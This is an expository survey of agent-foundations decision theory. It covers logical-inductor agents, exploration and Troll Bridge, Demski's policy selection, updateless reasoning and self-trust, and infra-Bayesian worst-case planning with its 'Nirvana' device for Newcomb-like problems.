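Exploration can make an agent do badly against a perfect predictor. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the predictor fills box B only if the agent would one-box on seeing it full, so the agent one-boxes every time it sees a full box. After enough such days, the price of "I will one-box", given a full box, must approach 1, and the price of two-boxing falls below $\varepsilon$. An agent that takes any act priced below $\varepsilon$ would then take both boxes if box B were full. The predictor foresees this and leaves the box empty. The agent therefore sees a full box only a limited number of times, and afterwards the box stays empty because the agent would still two-box if it were full.

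A weak predictor causes the opposite problem. In Agent Simulates Predictor, the predictor can't tell when the agent will explore, so the agent learns that exploring doesn't change the prediction. The agent could decide when to explore using an early stage of the inductor that takes little compute, so that even a slow predictor could work out the decision. But by the time the agent acts, the inductor has already calculated whether the agent will explore. If it won't, the inductor's probability for the action the agent won't take is again close to zero, and the conditional estimates are as unreliable as before.

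Eisenstat suggested using proofs as well as prices. If the inductor gives price 1 to everything proved so far and keeps its prices consistent with simple logical combinations, it solves Garrabrant's five-and-ten example without exploring, because a short proof derives the payoff from the act. He did not think this extended to the general problem, in which the agent can't prove the payoffs of its acts and has to generalise from experience.

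In another proposal, Benson-Tilsen's *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, each trader receives a possible act as input and predicts what would happen if the agent took it. The agent chooses an act by comparing these predictions. Once the outcome is known, the scheme scores each trader on its predictions for the act the agent took. A trader that does well on those acts gains influence over the estimates for the others, which is reasonable if its method carries over from one act to another. But a trader could predict the results of taken acts correctly and make arbitrary predictions about the rest. Benson-Tilsen thought the scheme probably still suffered from spurious counterfactuals, and offered it as a baseline.

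The Troll Bridge problem shows why better estimates might not be enough. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow it up if the agent crosses only because it is exploring. Suppose the agent could prove "if I cross, the bridge blows up". It would then cross only when exploring, and the troll would blow up the bridge. So if the statement is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, it is therefore provable. The agent never crosses deliberately, although the troll would have let it pass. An inductor's conditional estimates must agree with this proof once it appears on the list of theorems.

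*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* seeks a solution in which the agent crosses the bridge while still giving probability 1 to whatever has been proved. It notes that causal decision theory easily provides one, if "causal" covers any theory that evaluates acts with counterfactuals, whether physical or logical. Such an agent can accept the proof that it won't cross safely and still hold that the bridge would have stood if it had crossed. The agent needs a source for these counterfactuals, and *Logical Induction* does not provide one. That paper expresses the hope that an inductor has sensible beliefs about what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false, at least before a proof appears, but it contains no theorem to that effect.

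### Facts the agent can't set aside

Garrabrant's second obstacle concerns an agent that knows too much. He removes the first difficulty by making the predictor very powerful, so that it foresees every exploration, and then adds a bit $b_n$, equally likely to be 0 or 1, that the agent knows and the predictor doesn't. The agent again takes 5 or 10, and its payoff is

$$U_n = \frac{A_n + b_n \cdot 100 \cdot \mathbb{Q}_n(A_n = 5 \mid b_n = 0)}{1000},$$

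where $\mathbb{Q}_n$ is the predictor's probability. If the bit is 1, the agent gets a large reward for being the kind of agent that would have taken the 5 if the bit had been 0.

Once the agent knows the bit, it always gets more by taking the 10. If $b_n = 0$, there is no reward, and if $b_n = 1$, the reward depends on what the agent would have done if the bit had been 0, which its present act can't affect. So it takes the 10 either way and averages about 0.010. An agent that took the 5 on a 0 and the 10 on a 1 would get 0.005 half the time and 0.110 the other half, for an average of 0.0575. Before learning the bit, the agent would want to commit to this policy, just as it would want to commit to paying before the coin toss in counterfactual mugging.

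Garrabrant regards such situations as common. Someone who has no secret may still refuse to answer a question, even though this does them some social harm, because refusing protects them when they do have one. Poker players likewise play some hands at a loss to keep opponents from reading their other hands.

An updateless agent with Bayesian beliefs would take the 5 on a 0 and the 10 on a 1, because it chooses from its prior, in which the bit is still uncertain. A logical inductor has no comparable prior. Its prices change as it calculates more, and the late prices don't show what the agent would have thought without a particular result. Conditioning doesn't recover this either, because a sentence the inductor has refuted has a price near zero, and estimates conditional on it may be worthless. Garrabrant mentions universal inductors, an earlier construction meant to give logical uncertainty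 such a prior, but they don't work for this purpose. A more direct approach is to save an early state of the market and use it to choose the policy.

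## Choosing a policy before the long calculation

In some problems, an agent does better if its act doesn't depend on what it has calculated. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Abram Demski, 2017) proposes dividing the decision into two stages. The agent first runs a logical inductor for a short time and uses the early prices to choose a policy. It then runs the inductor for much longer and applies the policy to the later prices to select an act. Demski called this a "dirty hack", but it gives good answers in several problems that the agents LIEDT and LICDT get wrong.

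### Two stages of one market

Suppose the agent must act on the prices of day $n$, written $\mathbb{P}_n$. It chooses its policy on an earlier day $m = f(n)$, where $f$ grows much more slowly than $n$. Demski's example is $f(n) = \log n$. With logarithms to base 2, an agent that will run its market for about a million days chooses its policy on day 20.

A policy here is a program that receives the whole list of prices $\mathbb{P}_n$ and outputs an act. One policy takes the act with the highest conditional estimate, as LIEDT does. Another takes one box whatever the prices are. Let $\Pi_n$ be the set of policies the agent considers. It looks for

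$$\text{best}_n = \arg\max_{p \in \Pi_n} \mathbb{E}_m\big(U(x) \mid f(x) = m \text{ and policy}(x) = p\big)$$

and then acts according to

$$A(n) = \text{policy}_n(\mathbb{P}_n),$$

where $\text{policy}_n$ is $\text{best}_n$, except on the rare occasions when the agent explores by picking a policy at random.

The formula refers to an unspecified problem $x$ because $n$ may be too long for the early market. If $n = 2^{1000}$, then $n$ has 1,001 binary digits, but $m = 1{,}000$ has only ten. On day 1,000, traders may not yet deal in sentences that contain $n$, but they can deal in sentences about a problem whose early stage is day 1,000. Demski gives the traders exponential instead of polynomial time to make sure they price such sentences well. The policy can still use the real $n$ when it runs.

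The early market can't predict when the agent will explore, because that depends on a sentence about the market's own price on day $m$. Anyone with somewhat more computing power than the early market can predict it. Policy selection also compares the policies early, before the agent knows whether it will explore. This avoids the unreliable estimates of an agent that makes only its exploration decision early. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent tries each policy often enough to correct a wrong estimate, so it learns to take the ten.

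The set $\Pi_n$ has to grow so that it eventually includes the best policy, but it must grow slowly. Suppose a thousand policies are each worth 0.5 and the estimates are off by up to 0.1 in either direction. The highest estimate will then probably be almost 0.6. Traders can profit by betting against every policy near the top, which lowers the estimates, but they need time to find those policies. Demski thought some rate of growth would be slow enough but did not work out which.

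### What an early choice gets right

In Agent Simulates Predictor, the predictor runs the inductor for only $g(n)$ days, fewer than $n$. An agent that decides on day $n$ already knows the forecast, so it two-boxes, and the predictor expects that. An agent that uses policy selection instead chooses a policy on day $f(n)$, well before day $g(n)$, when it doesn't yet know the forecast. The predictor has time to repeat the agent's comparison of policies, so the forecast varies with the policy, and the agent estimates that one-boxing will earn the most. The agent later works out the forecast but still one-boxes, because its policy ignores the forecast.

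The best policy depends on how the predictor fills the box. If it puts in the million whenever it gives one-boxing a probability of at least 95 percent, the agent does best to one-box slightly more than 95 percent of the time. At 96 percent, it receives 1,000,040 dollars on average. If the predictor fills the box in proportion to its credence that the agent will one-box, the agent does best to one-box every time.

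The method works only if $f(n)$ is small compared with $g(n)$, since a predictor that stops before day $f(n)$ can't work out the policy. A far more powerful predictor easily meets this condition. But LIEDT and LICDT already one-box against a predictor that knows their act. Against a strong predictor, choosing a policy early helps mainly when the payoff depends on what the agent would have done with different information.

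Counterfactual mugging is a problem of this kind. In the version with a logical coin, a distant digit of pi replaces the coin toss. The predictor asks for the 100 dollars if the digit is even and may pay the 10,000 if it is odd. By day $n$, the agent may have calculated that the digit is even. But if the digit was too hard for the early market to compute, the agent gave each case a probability of one half on the earlier day $f(n)$. It therefore chose a policy of paying, as it would before an ordinary toss, and it follows that policy when asked.

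The same reasoning applies to the secret bit in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*. If the early market can't compute the bit, the agent chooses the better policy of taking the 5 on a 0 and the 10 on a 1.

LIEDT and LICDT paid the sender of a letter because refusing was a sign that a disaster had happened. This problem is usually called XOR blackmail. In Demski's version, the predictor simulates how an agent with the letter responds, whether or not the predictor actually sends one. When the real agent chooses its policy, it doesn't know whether it will get a letter. The probability of disaster is the same whether its policy is to pay or to refuse, so it chooses to refuse.

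Choosing a policy early doesn't let an agent ignore what it knew from the start. Demski imagines a creator who inspects an agent's code and runs the agent only if it will predictably plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant them, but it prefers planting to never existing. If the early market's prices leave it uncertain whether the creator will run the agent, the agent chooses to plant. But if the agent already knows from its axioms or its senses that it exists, planting seems only to make it worse off.

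### The proof that stops the agent at the bridge

Policy selection seems to fail on Troll Bridge. Staying off the bridge yields 5, crossing deliberately yields 10, and crossing while exploring yields 0 because the troll blows up the bridge. An agent that starts out pessimistic about crossing crosses only when it explores, and each explosion seems to confirm its pessimism. Demski argues, crediting mainly Sam Eisenstat, that an agent with favourable early beliefs also ends up refusing to cross.

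Let $C_n$ be the statement "if the agent crosses in problem $n$, its payoff is 0", and let $\Box_{f(n)} C_n$ mean that the market's theorem prover has proved $C_n$ by day $f(n)$. The argument assumes that $n$ is large enough for the early prices to be nearly consistent with what the prover has found.

1. Suppose that $\Box_{f(n)} C_n$ holds and that the agent crosses.
2. Either the agent is exploring or its best policy crosses.
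3. The early market has a proof that crossing pays 0, and staying pays 5. So the best policy doesn't cross.
4. The agent must therefore be exploring. The troll blows up the bridge, and the payoff is 0.
5. So if the agent crosses, its payoff is 0, which is what $C_n$ states. This shows that $\Box_{f(n)} C_n \to C_n$.
6. The agent can follow this reasoning. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove $C_n$ itself.
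7. Once the early market has that proof, the best policy never crosses.

A slower $f$ only delays the result. The agent may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, but if $f$ keeps growing, day $f(n)$ eventually comes after the discovery of the proof. The agent then stops crossing the bridge, despite its record of safe crossings.

Demski had not checked the proof in detail, and Paul Christiano doubted it in the discussion of the post. Christiano suggested considering a market in which a trader who wants to cross starts with 90 percent of the wealth. Demski replied that this trader loses its influence at once if prices jump to 1 as soon as the prover finds a proof. He added that the argument might fail at that step if prices move quickly towards 1 instead of jumping there, though he would be surprised if it did.

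Refusing to cross is not obviously a mistake. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives an abstract version of the problem without a troll, in which crossing yields 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't. An agent that acts only on proofs has some excuse for staying put, since it can't prove that its own axioms are consistent. An agent that weighs probabilities has less of an excuse, because it should be able to accept a small risk of an explosion for a large gain. But the Löbian proof makes it certain of the explosion, so it would refuse to cross even if staying put yielded 0 and the explosion yielded only a millionth of a unit less.

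If the agent never explored, the troll would have no reason to blow up the bridge. But the agent needs exploration, or a rule like "playing chicken with the universe", to avoid spurious proofs by Löb's theorem in the five-and-ten problem, and such a rule makes another bad argument from Löb's theorem possible in the troll bridge problem.

### How early to choose

The agent should choose its policy after its beliefs become sensible but before it learns the facts it would do better to ignore. Nothing guarantees such a time exists. A logical inductor can assign almost any probabilities on day 20, for example, since its guarantees apply only in the long run.

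A slower $f$ lets the agent pay in a counterfactual mugging whose logical coin is easier to compute. But if the coin is the answer to a simple sum, the agent can treat both answers as possible only by choosing its policy before it can do the sum, when its other beliefs are just as crude. Demski regarded this as a real trade-off and offered no principle for choosing $f$. His positive results describe the agent's behavior in the limit, and the agent also takes longer to reach that behavior with a slower $f$.

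*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* gives a reason to doubt that there is a single correct stage. Someone outside a decision problem can put different agents into it and compare how they do. The agent inside can't do this directly, because its act is already a fact about the world, even if it hasn't worked out what it will do. It can recover something like the outside view by going back to an early stage, but each stage gives a different version of the problem, and none stands out as the right one.

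Readers proposed several ways to avoid the choice. Stuart Armstrong asked whether the agent could look for muggings at the very beginning and immediately decide how to respond. Demski replied that the agent's first beliefs wouldn't be good enough to recognise a mugging. Richard Ngo suggested a third stage, in which the market on day $f(f(n))$ determines how the market on day $f(n)$ should choose the policy. If $f$ is the base-2 logarithm and $n$ is a million, the market on day 4 would determine how the market on day 20 should choose.

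Martín Soto, who had worked with Demski on the problem, answered that more stages give more protection against harmful knowledge but leave the first choice to an even less sensible market. He also argued that the problem has no general solution, because the agent can rely on a market that has taken in either too little information or too much. To stop at the right point, the agent must already know which information to take in. Unless it is lucky with its starting beliefs, it can know that only by thinking, which means taking in information.

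Soto's argument allows for an $f$ chosen to suit the problems an agent actually meets. Demski similarly preferred to follow human intuitions about what to ignore, since errors in either direction can be serious. An agent that ignores too much may let beings that don't exist influence its actions, and one that ignores too little may miss chances to cooperate.

### Deciding fact by fact

An agent could treat each piece of information separately instead of ignoring everything it learns after a certain day. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) shows what this would involve, using another version of counterfactual mugging. The predictor's coin has an unknown bias, and every bias is equally likely. The agent sees some practice tosses before the one that counts. If that toss lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for 10 dollars. If it lands tails, the predictor may pay the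 agent 100 dollars, depending on what the agent would have done on heads.

In Version A, the predictor considers only what the agent would have done after the same practice tosses, so the agent should use those tosses to estimate the bias and pay if the probability of heads is below 10/11. After eight heads in eight tosses, that probability is 9/10, and a policy of paying gains $-9 + 10 = 1$ dollar on average. After ten heads in ten tosses, the probability is 11/12, and the policy loses about 83 cents on average.

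In Version B, the predictor pays with a probability equal to the agent's chance of paying, averaged over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen. Paying after one run of tosses then earns the agent money even if the coin would have produced a different run. So the agent should pay no matter which tosses it saw, as if the coin were fair.

The agent should therefore use the practice tosses when the predictor takes them into account and ignore them when the predictor doesn't. Demski and colleagues express the general idea by dividing an estimate among possible observations $o$:

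$$\mathbb{E}(u \mid \phi) = \sum_o P(o \mid \phi)\,\mathbb{E}(u \mid \phi, o),$$

where $\phi$ is the agent's planned response to one particular observation. If $\phi$ hardly changes the probabilities of the observations or the payoffs after the others, the agent can act on what it has seen in the ordinary way. An agent with this rule would ignore information only when it had a reason to. Demski and colleagues don't yet know how to obtain the same behaviour for the results of calculations, partly because it is unclear what counts as an observation when an agent merely thinks for longer.

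The earlier *A Failed Attempt at Updatelessness Using Universal Inductors* involves a related distinction. It aimed for an agent that was updateless about the results of its computations, but produced one that was updateless about which logical theory it was in.

*UDT1.01*, a series of posts by Diffractor (2024), considers how much computation it takes to search for a policy. In a ten-step problem with two possible observations and two acts at each step, a policy has to fix an act for 1,023 different histories, so there are about $10^{308}$ policies. The agent can't rely on a shortcut to find the best one, because for any policy, some possible environment rewards it and punishes all others. *UDT1.01* concludes that, in practice, an agent must assume a more restricted class of environments and learn which of them it is in.

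*UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea* uses separate terms for an act's effects on the future, on the past and on branches the agent isn't in. Another term accounts for the earlier self's expectation that its later self will make mistakes. An agent can limit the weight it gives to everything except the ordinary effects on the future, which makes sense if unusual predictors are rare. Diffractor promised that the eighth of ten posts would give an algorithm, but the contents page lists only five posts.

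### Delegating to a later self

Choosing a policy early is simple when the agent is uncertain only about what it will observe. In the usual models, the agent reasons as well at the start as it ever will, so it can make a table that gives an act for each observation and later just look up the act.

An agent that is uncertain about calculations can't decide in advance what to do for every result it might reach. The table would be far too big, and its later self will be the better reasoner. So the early agent picks a program and leaves the rest of the thinking to that program. In effect, it delegates to a stronger agent that it doesn't understand, much as someone might rely on a far more powerful adviser, but with the advantage of having designed the adviser.

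The early self wants the later self's knowledge, but the later self's accuracy isn't enough to justify always letting it decide. A logical inductor trusts its own later prices in nearly the sense that Dorst and colleagues call Total Trust. But in counterfactual mugging, a later self that chose the act it judged best would refuse to pay because it knew the digit, and the early self would regret having let it decide. Total Trust doesn't cover such cases, because the predictor's payment depends on the policy.

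Policy selection handles this by choosing early which program will use the knowledge. Demski thought a chosen policy probably wouldn't replace itself with another fast one, since it could look up what the other policy would do and copy it. However, the agent can't think for longer about which policy to follow unless the one it chose early happens to allow that.

Demski and colleagues define trust between an earlier and a later agent by asking whether the earlier one would change the later one if it could. It trusts the later agent if it doesn't prefer to modify it. They prove some results for two versions of UDT. In the first formulation, UDT 1.0, the agent uses its original beliefs $p$ to choose one act at a time:

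$$\pi^*(o) = \arg\max_a \mathbb{E}_p\big(u \mid \pi^*(o) = a\big).$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the agent's policy, $o$ is what it observes and $a$ is an act. UDT 1.1 chooses the entire policy at once:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_p\big(u \mid \pi^* = \pi\big).$$

The difference between UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1 matters when the agent has to coordinate with itself. Suppose it presses a red or a green button, forgets which, and then presses again, knowing this is the second time. It gets 10 dollars for two green presses, 5 for two red ones and nothing for one of each. If a UDT 1.0 agent thinks its other press is red with probability $r$, it expects $5r$ from red and $10(1-r)$ from green, so it presses red when $r$ is above 2/3. A UDT 1.1 agent compares whole policies, so it presses green both times.

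A UDT 1.1 agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if its payoff depends only on its behaviour and not on how it came to behave that way, because any policy that includes self-modification has an equivalent that produces the same behaviour without it. But a single calculation has already chosen the whole policy, so the earlier agent isn't really trusting its successor. Demski and colleagues want a result that meets what they call the Vingean Principle, under which an agent must be able to trust a successor whose particular choices it can't predict.

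Demski and colleagues come closer with UDT 1.0. The agent knows that its later self will follow the same rule, but not which acts the rule will produce. They prove that it still doesn't strictly prefer to modify itself. The theorem assumes that each modification changes only one response, that the separate choices fit together well, and that the agent expects its later choice to be at least as valuable as the best option it could name now. They compare this last assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and admit that it almost violates the principle they set out to satisfy.

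These theorems, which the paper calls mathematical sketches, use one fixed set of beliefs and don't cover a later self that has calculated more. Extending them requires the agent's thinking to look like a series of observations, but a sentence that lists every price on a given day is longer than any sentence the market prices on that day. The early market therefore has no useful beliefs about what it might believe later.

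Eisenstat's unpublished Bayesian Logical Induction adds rules for these long sentences. Let $Q$ be a possible list of tomorrow's prices, and let $Q[\phi]$ be the price it gives to a sentence $\phi$. Today's price must satisfy

$$\mathbb{P}_{n-1}(\phi) = \sum_Q \mathbb{P}_{n-1}(\mathbb{Q}_n = Q)\; Q[\phi],$$

where $\mathbb{Q}_n$ is the actual list for day $n$. If the price of $\phi$ will be either 0.9 or 0.3 tomorrow, with equal probability, it must be 0.6 today. The agent can then treat tomorrow's price list as an observation and choose in advance how to respond to it. But a market could also satisfy the equation by being certain that its prices will never change, which is false and of no use for planning. Demski and colleagues conclude that the rules need further conditions, and they only conjecture that a suitable set would yield a theorem about trust.

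### When the other party also chooses early

Choosing a policy early works well when the other party responds to the choice. A predictor that reads the agent's program before acting does respond, so the agent benefits from having settled on a policy. If both parties fix their policies without looking at each other, neither can adapt to the other's choice.

Suppose two different agents each press one of the two buttons, and both receive the same payoffs as before. UDT 1.1 made one agent press green twice because a single calculation determined both presses. Two agents with different starting beliefs don't share such a calculation. One may press red because it thinks the probability that the other will press red is above 2/3, while the other presses green, and both get nothing. They could learn what to expect by watching each other play for a while, but if they choose their policies early,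 they must do so without most of that experience.

Many games have several outcomes in which no player would want to change their choice alone, and the players have to arrive at the same one. Game theorists call this the equilibrium selection problem. Choosing a policy instead of an act makes it harder, because there are many more policies and less time to compare them. If each party wants the other to adapt to its policy, both have a reason to race to commit first.

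For the Prisoner's Dilemma, Demski suggested a policy called NicerBot, which cooperates with a probability slightly higher than its credence that the other player will cooperate. When two NicerBots play repeatedly, each raises the other's credence until both nearly always cooperate. But NicerBot isn't the best reply to itself, since a player can gain by cooperating slightly less often than its partner expects. Demski also expected the outcome to change greatly if the players chose their policies at different stages of calculation, as players of very unequal power might.

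### The price of ignoring information

An updateless agent still learns, but it decides in advance which of its acts may depend on which information. After it works out a digit of pi, it can pay a mugger as if it didn't know the digit and still use the digit to win an ordinary bet. If it correctly distinguishes these cases using its early beliefs, ignoring the digit with the mugger doesn't make it do worse on the bet.

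The cost comes from sorting them badly. Suppose some muggers are cheats, who take the 100 dollars when the digit is even but never pay the 10,000 when it is odd. If a fraction $c$ of muggers are honest, a policy of always paying is worth

$$-50 + 5{,}000\,c$$

dollars per encounter, so it makes a profit only if $c$ is above 0.01. An early market that puts $c$ at 0.02 expects to gain 50 dollars. If the true figure is 0.001, the agent loses 45 dollars each time, and it goes on paying after it has learned the true figure. A better policy would ignore the digit but respond to evidence of cheating. To choose that policy, the early market must already understand that the two kinds of information call for different treatment.

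The agent can't avoid this by learning everything first and then deciding what to ignore, because that decision would depend on what it had learned. Once it knows that the digit is even, it has no more reason to ignore that fact than to pay.

A possible compromise is for an agent to be updateless about observations but always act on the results of its calculations. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking. It still pays when the mugger tosses an ordinary coin, but refuses when the mugger uses a digit of pi that the agent has computed. This policy loses little if logical coins are rare. However, bargaining between parties that can predict each other may have the same structure, since a party that works out what the other will do and responds to it can lose out to one that committed itself without predicting the other. The agent could make such a commitment too, but it would have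 to choose the terms before doing the calculation that would show whether they were wise.

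## Planning for the worst case when the predictor cannot be modelled

An agent that chooses its policy early needs sensible beliefs about the predictor by then, and it may have none if the predictor is far stronger. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel (Diffractor) developed infra-Bayesianism for agents in this position. The agent describes what it can of its environment, leaves the rest open, and picks the policy with the best worst-case payoff.

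### An environment larger than the agent's hypotheses

A Bayesian agent starts with a list of hypotheses, each a complete probabilistic description of its environment, and gives more weight to those that predict well. If the true description is on the list, the agent's forecasts converge on the truth. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy explains why this condition fails when the environment contains a predictor. The agent has to calculate with all its hypotheses, so each must take less computation than the agent itself. A predictor that simulates the agent takes more, so no hypothesis on the list describes the predictor exactly. Reflective oracles avoid this problem, but Kosoy considers them fragile because the agents must agree on an oracle in advance.

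A Bayesian agent whose hypotheses are all false has, in general, no guarantee that updating will make its beliefs useful. Suppose a stronger party chooses an endless sequence of bits. Before each bit, the agent can take a bet that wins 1.10 if the bit is 1 and loses 1 if it is 0. If all the agent's hypotheses give each bit an independent 50% chance of being 1, it expects to gain 0.05 per bet and always accepts. The stronger party can make every bit 0, and the agent will keep betting however many times it loses.

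### Leaving part of the environment open

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can state that the even bits are 0 and leave the odd bits open. Formally, it is the set of all probability distributions in which the even bits are certain to be 0. Averaging over this set would give an ordinary distribution again, with definite odds for the odd bits, so the agent considers the worst member of the set instead. If $S$ is the set of environments that a hypothesis allows, the agent chooses the policy

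$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \min_{e \in S} \mathbb{E}_{\pi,e}(U),$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{\pi,e}(U)$ is the expected payoff of policy $\pi$ in environment $e$. This is the policy with the highest security level against everything the hypothesis leaves open. In the example, the agent declines every bet on an odd bit.

The worst case depends on which choices the agent considers together. Suppose an event has a probability somewhere between 0.3 and 0.45. A ticket that pays 1 if the event happens costs 0.35, and a ticket that pays 1 if it doesn't costs 0.60. Each ticket alone loses 0.05 on average in its worst case, so an agent that considers them separately would decline both. But together they cost 0.95 and always pay 1, so the agent should buy both.

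An agent that looks only at the situation in front of it can therefore depart from its own best plan. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (Diffractor and Vanessa, 2020) gives an example in which the agent sees a fair coin toss and then says "heads" or "tails". The agent is in one of two environments, COPY or REVERSE HEADS, and has no probabilities for which. In COPY, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, if the coin landed heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". If the coin landed tails, it earns 0.5 whatever it says.

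| Policy | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Name the side that came up | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Name the other side | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The best plan is to say "tails" every time. But if the coin lands heads and the agent then considers only what it can still earn, both answers look equally good, because each earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. The agent therefore no longer has a reason to follow the plan.

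The infra-Bayesian update rule prevents this by recording what the agent would have earned on the branch that didn't happen. Saying "tails" after tails would have contributed 0.5 to its expected payoff in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. With these amounts included, saying "heads" now is worth 1 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" is worth 0.5 and 0.75. The worst case is therefore 0.25 for "heads" and 0.5 for "tails", as in the table, so the agent says "tails". The general rule stores each possibility as a pair $(\lambda\mu, b)$, where $\mu$ is a probability distribution, $\lambda$ is its remaining weight and $b$ is the value from branches that observation has ruled out. *Belief functions and decision theory*, a later post in the same series, proves that the agent's earlier self always agrees with choices made this way.

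If the agent could randomise secretly, it could do better still, guaranteeing 0.625 by saying "tails" three times in four after heads and always after tails. Diffractor and Vanessa use only deterministic policies, partly because they don't want to assume that the agent has random bits the environment can't read. Any device the agent uses to randomise is itself part of the environment and may be biased or insecure.

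An agent with several hypotheses gives each one a weight $\zeta_i$ and maximises the weighted sum of their worst cases:

$$\max_\pi \sum_i \zeta_i \min_{e \in S_i} \mathbb{E}_{\pi,e}(U).$$

The agent learns by changing the weights it gives to a collection of hypotheses. If some policy could learn every hypothesis in the collection, and the agent cares enough about the distant future, its payoff is eventually at least what any true hypothesis guarantees. This guarantee resembles the one for boundedly rational inductive agents, but here the agent plans across rounds.

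### An unlimited reward for proving the predictor wrong

Worst-case planning alone gives the wrong answer in Newcomb's problem. If the agent leaves the contents of box B open, one-boxing guarantees nothing and two-boxing guarantees $1,000. The agent needs a way to represent that the predictor foresees its choice. The hypotheses so far can't do this directly, because they specify how the environment responds to acts, not to policies.

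Kosoy and Appel solve this by including a separate environment for every policy the predictor might expect. In each one, the predictor has already acted on its forecast. If the agent then does something the forecast rules out, the game ends and the agent receives an unlimited reward, which they call Nirvana.

| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
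| Agent takes box B | 1,000,000 | unlimited | 1,000,000 |
| Agent takes both | unlimited | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A false forecast would give the agent an unlimited reward, so the worst case for either choice is a correct forecast. One-boxing then yields 1,000,000 and two-boxing yields 1,000, so the agent takes one box.

The agent doesn't try to reach Nirvana, because every policy has at least one environment in which the forecast is correct. The hypothesis is also consistent with everything the agent sees, as long as the predictor is always right. Kosoy later found a less artificial interpretation, in which a false forecast leads to an empty set of possibilities, which is how infra-Bayesianism represents a contradiction. The minimum over an empty set is infinite, so the unlimited reward follows from the mathematics.

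The device can also represent a predictor that makes mistakes. Each environment then has an assumed policy, which the predictor forecasts with some error, and the agent reaches Nirvana only if it departs from that policy. If the predictor is right 90 percent of the time, one-boxing is worth $900,000 on average and two-boxing $101,000. The agent needs a hypothesis that allows for errors, because a single mistake refutes the hypothesis that the predictor is always right.

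The agent can also be unsure whether anyone is predicting it. Let $\zeta$ be its weight on the hypothesis in the table, and suppose it puts the rest on a hypothesis that leaves the contents of box B open and has no unlimited reward. One-boxing then scores $1{,}000{,}000\,\zeta$, and two-boxing scores 1,000 under either hypothesis. One-boxing is better if $\zeta$ is above 0.001, the same threshold that an evidential agent applies to $\alpha - \beta$.

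In Newcomb's problem, the device gives the same answer as an evidential agent that is certain of the predictor. They differ in counterfactual mugging, where an evidential agent refuses to pay the 100 dollars once the coin has landed heads. An infra-Bayesian agent that planned to pay still counts the 5,000 dollars that tails would have added to its expected payoff. The worst case for paying is a predictor that expected payment, which gives $5{,}000 - 50 = 4{,}950$, while the worst case for refusing is a predictor that expected refusal, which gives 0. The agent therefore pays, as an updateless agent would. *Belief functions and decision theory* proves that the method chooses the same policy as UDT whenever the agent is sure which policy-dependent problem it faces, and the policy with the best worst case when several problems are possible.

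### Can learning be separated from deciding?

Kosoy and Demski debated a forerunner of this theory in 2019, in the comments on Finnveden's *Formalising decision theory is hard*. Kosoy objected that decision theorists usually take the agent's model of its situation as given and study only what the agent should do. She argued that a kind of model makes sense only together with a way of learning models of that kind. In Newcomb's problem, for example, the agent must have learned somehow that the predictor is reliable. If it learned this by playing repeatedly, it also learned that money appears when it takes one box.

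Demski agreed that the two problems belong together. Chris Leong, another commenter, was less convinced and replied that a model that treats them as separate can still be a good approximation, just as calculus works whether or not space is infinitely divisible.

Kosoy claimed that any reinforcement learning algorithm would come to one-box in the repeated game, because one-boxing earns more reward. Bell and colleagues later showed that this depends on the predictor, since a value-based learner may come to two-box if the predictor knows only the probabilities of its actions. Kosoy had raised this case later in the same exchange, saying that an agent would find it hard to learn from experience that a predictor was responding to its probabilities, though she thought a complicated incomplete model could represent it. An incomplete model, like an infra-Bayesian hypothesis, specifies some features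 of the environment and leaves others open.

She used XOR blackmail to show how such models guide learning. In the earlier example, the disaster has a probability of 0.01 and causes a loss of 2. One model specifies only that the disaster has this probability whatever the agent does, which guarantees an average of −0.02 per round to an agent that never pays. Another model specifies that paying prevents the disaster. This model also fits everything the agent sees, but it leaves open whether a letter will arrive. In its worst case there is no letter and the disaster happens, so it guarantees only −2. An agent that learns both models must do at least as well as the better guarantee. A policy of paying loses far more than 0.02 per round, so the agent has to learn to refuse.

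In 2019 Kosoy thought incomplete models couldn't handle counterfactual mugging unless the agent could make commitments, because she didn't see how an agent could learn that its payoff depended on what it would have done. The unlimited reward let her represent this dependence. She now holds that an agent playing repeatedly will reach the updateless payoff in many such problems, if its initial hypotheses include the right one.

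### A predictor slower than the agent

Demski asked what Kosoy's agent would do in Agent Simulates Predictor, where the agent can work out the forecast of a slower predictor. Kosoy answered that it depends on the predictor. If the predictor learns from the agent's past choices, it is simple enough for the agent to model completely. The agent then discovers that one-boxing for long enough gets the box filled, so it one-boxes. If the predictor analyses the agent's source code and ignores its choices, the agent eventually two-boxes.

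Kosoy doubted that we should expect an agent to do well in the second case. She had once joked about a "predictor" that is just one line of code, which always defects, plus a comment that it defects only because it knows the agent will. Demski accepted that some predictors are too weak for the agent to care about, but he wasn't satisfied with the first answer either. If the agent cares much more about the present than the future, it may two-box even against a predictor that learns. Suppose box B holds 10 if the agent one-boxed last time and nothing otherwise, and the other box holds 5. Two-boxing gains 5 now and costs 10 next time, so an agent that values next round's money at less than half of today's will take both boxes.

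In Kosoy's view, this agent is getting what it wants, since it prefers a small gain now to a larger one later. Demski thought the agent was making a mistake unrelated to its patience. He imagined giving the agent and the predictor each other's source code and time to think before the first round. The predictor might then recognise an agent disposed to one-box and fill the box at once, so even an impatient agent would do better with that disposition. The same problem arises in the last round of a long series, when there is no future reward left to protect.

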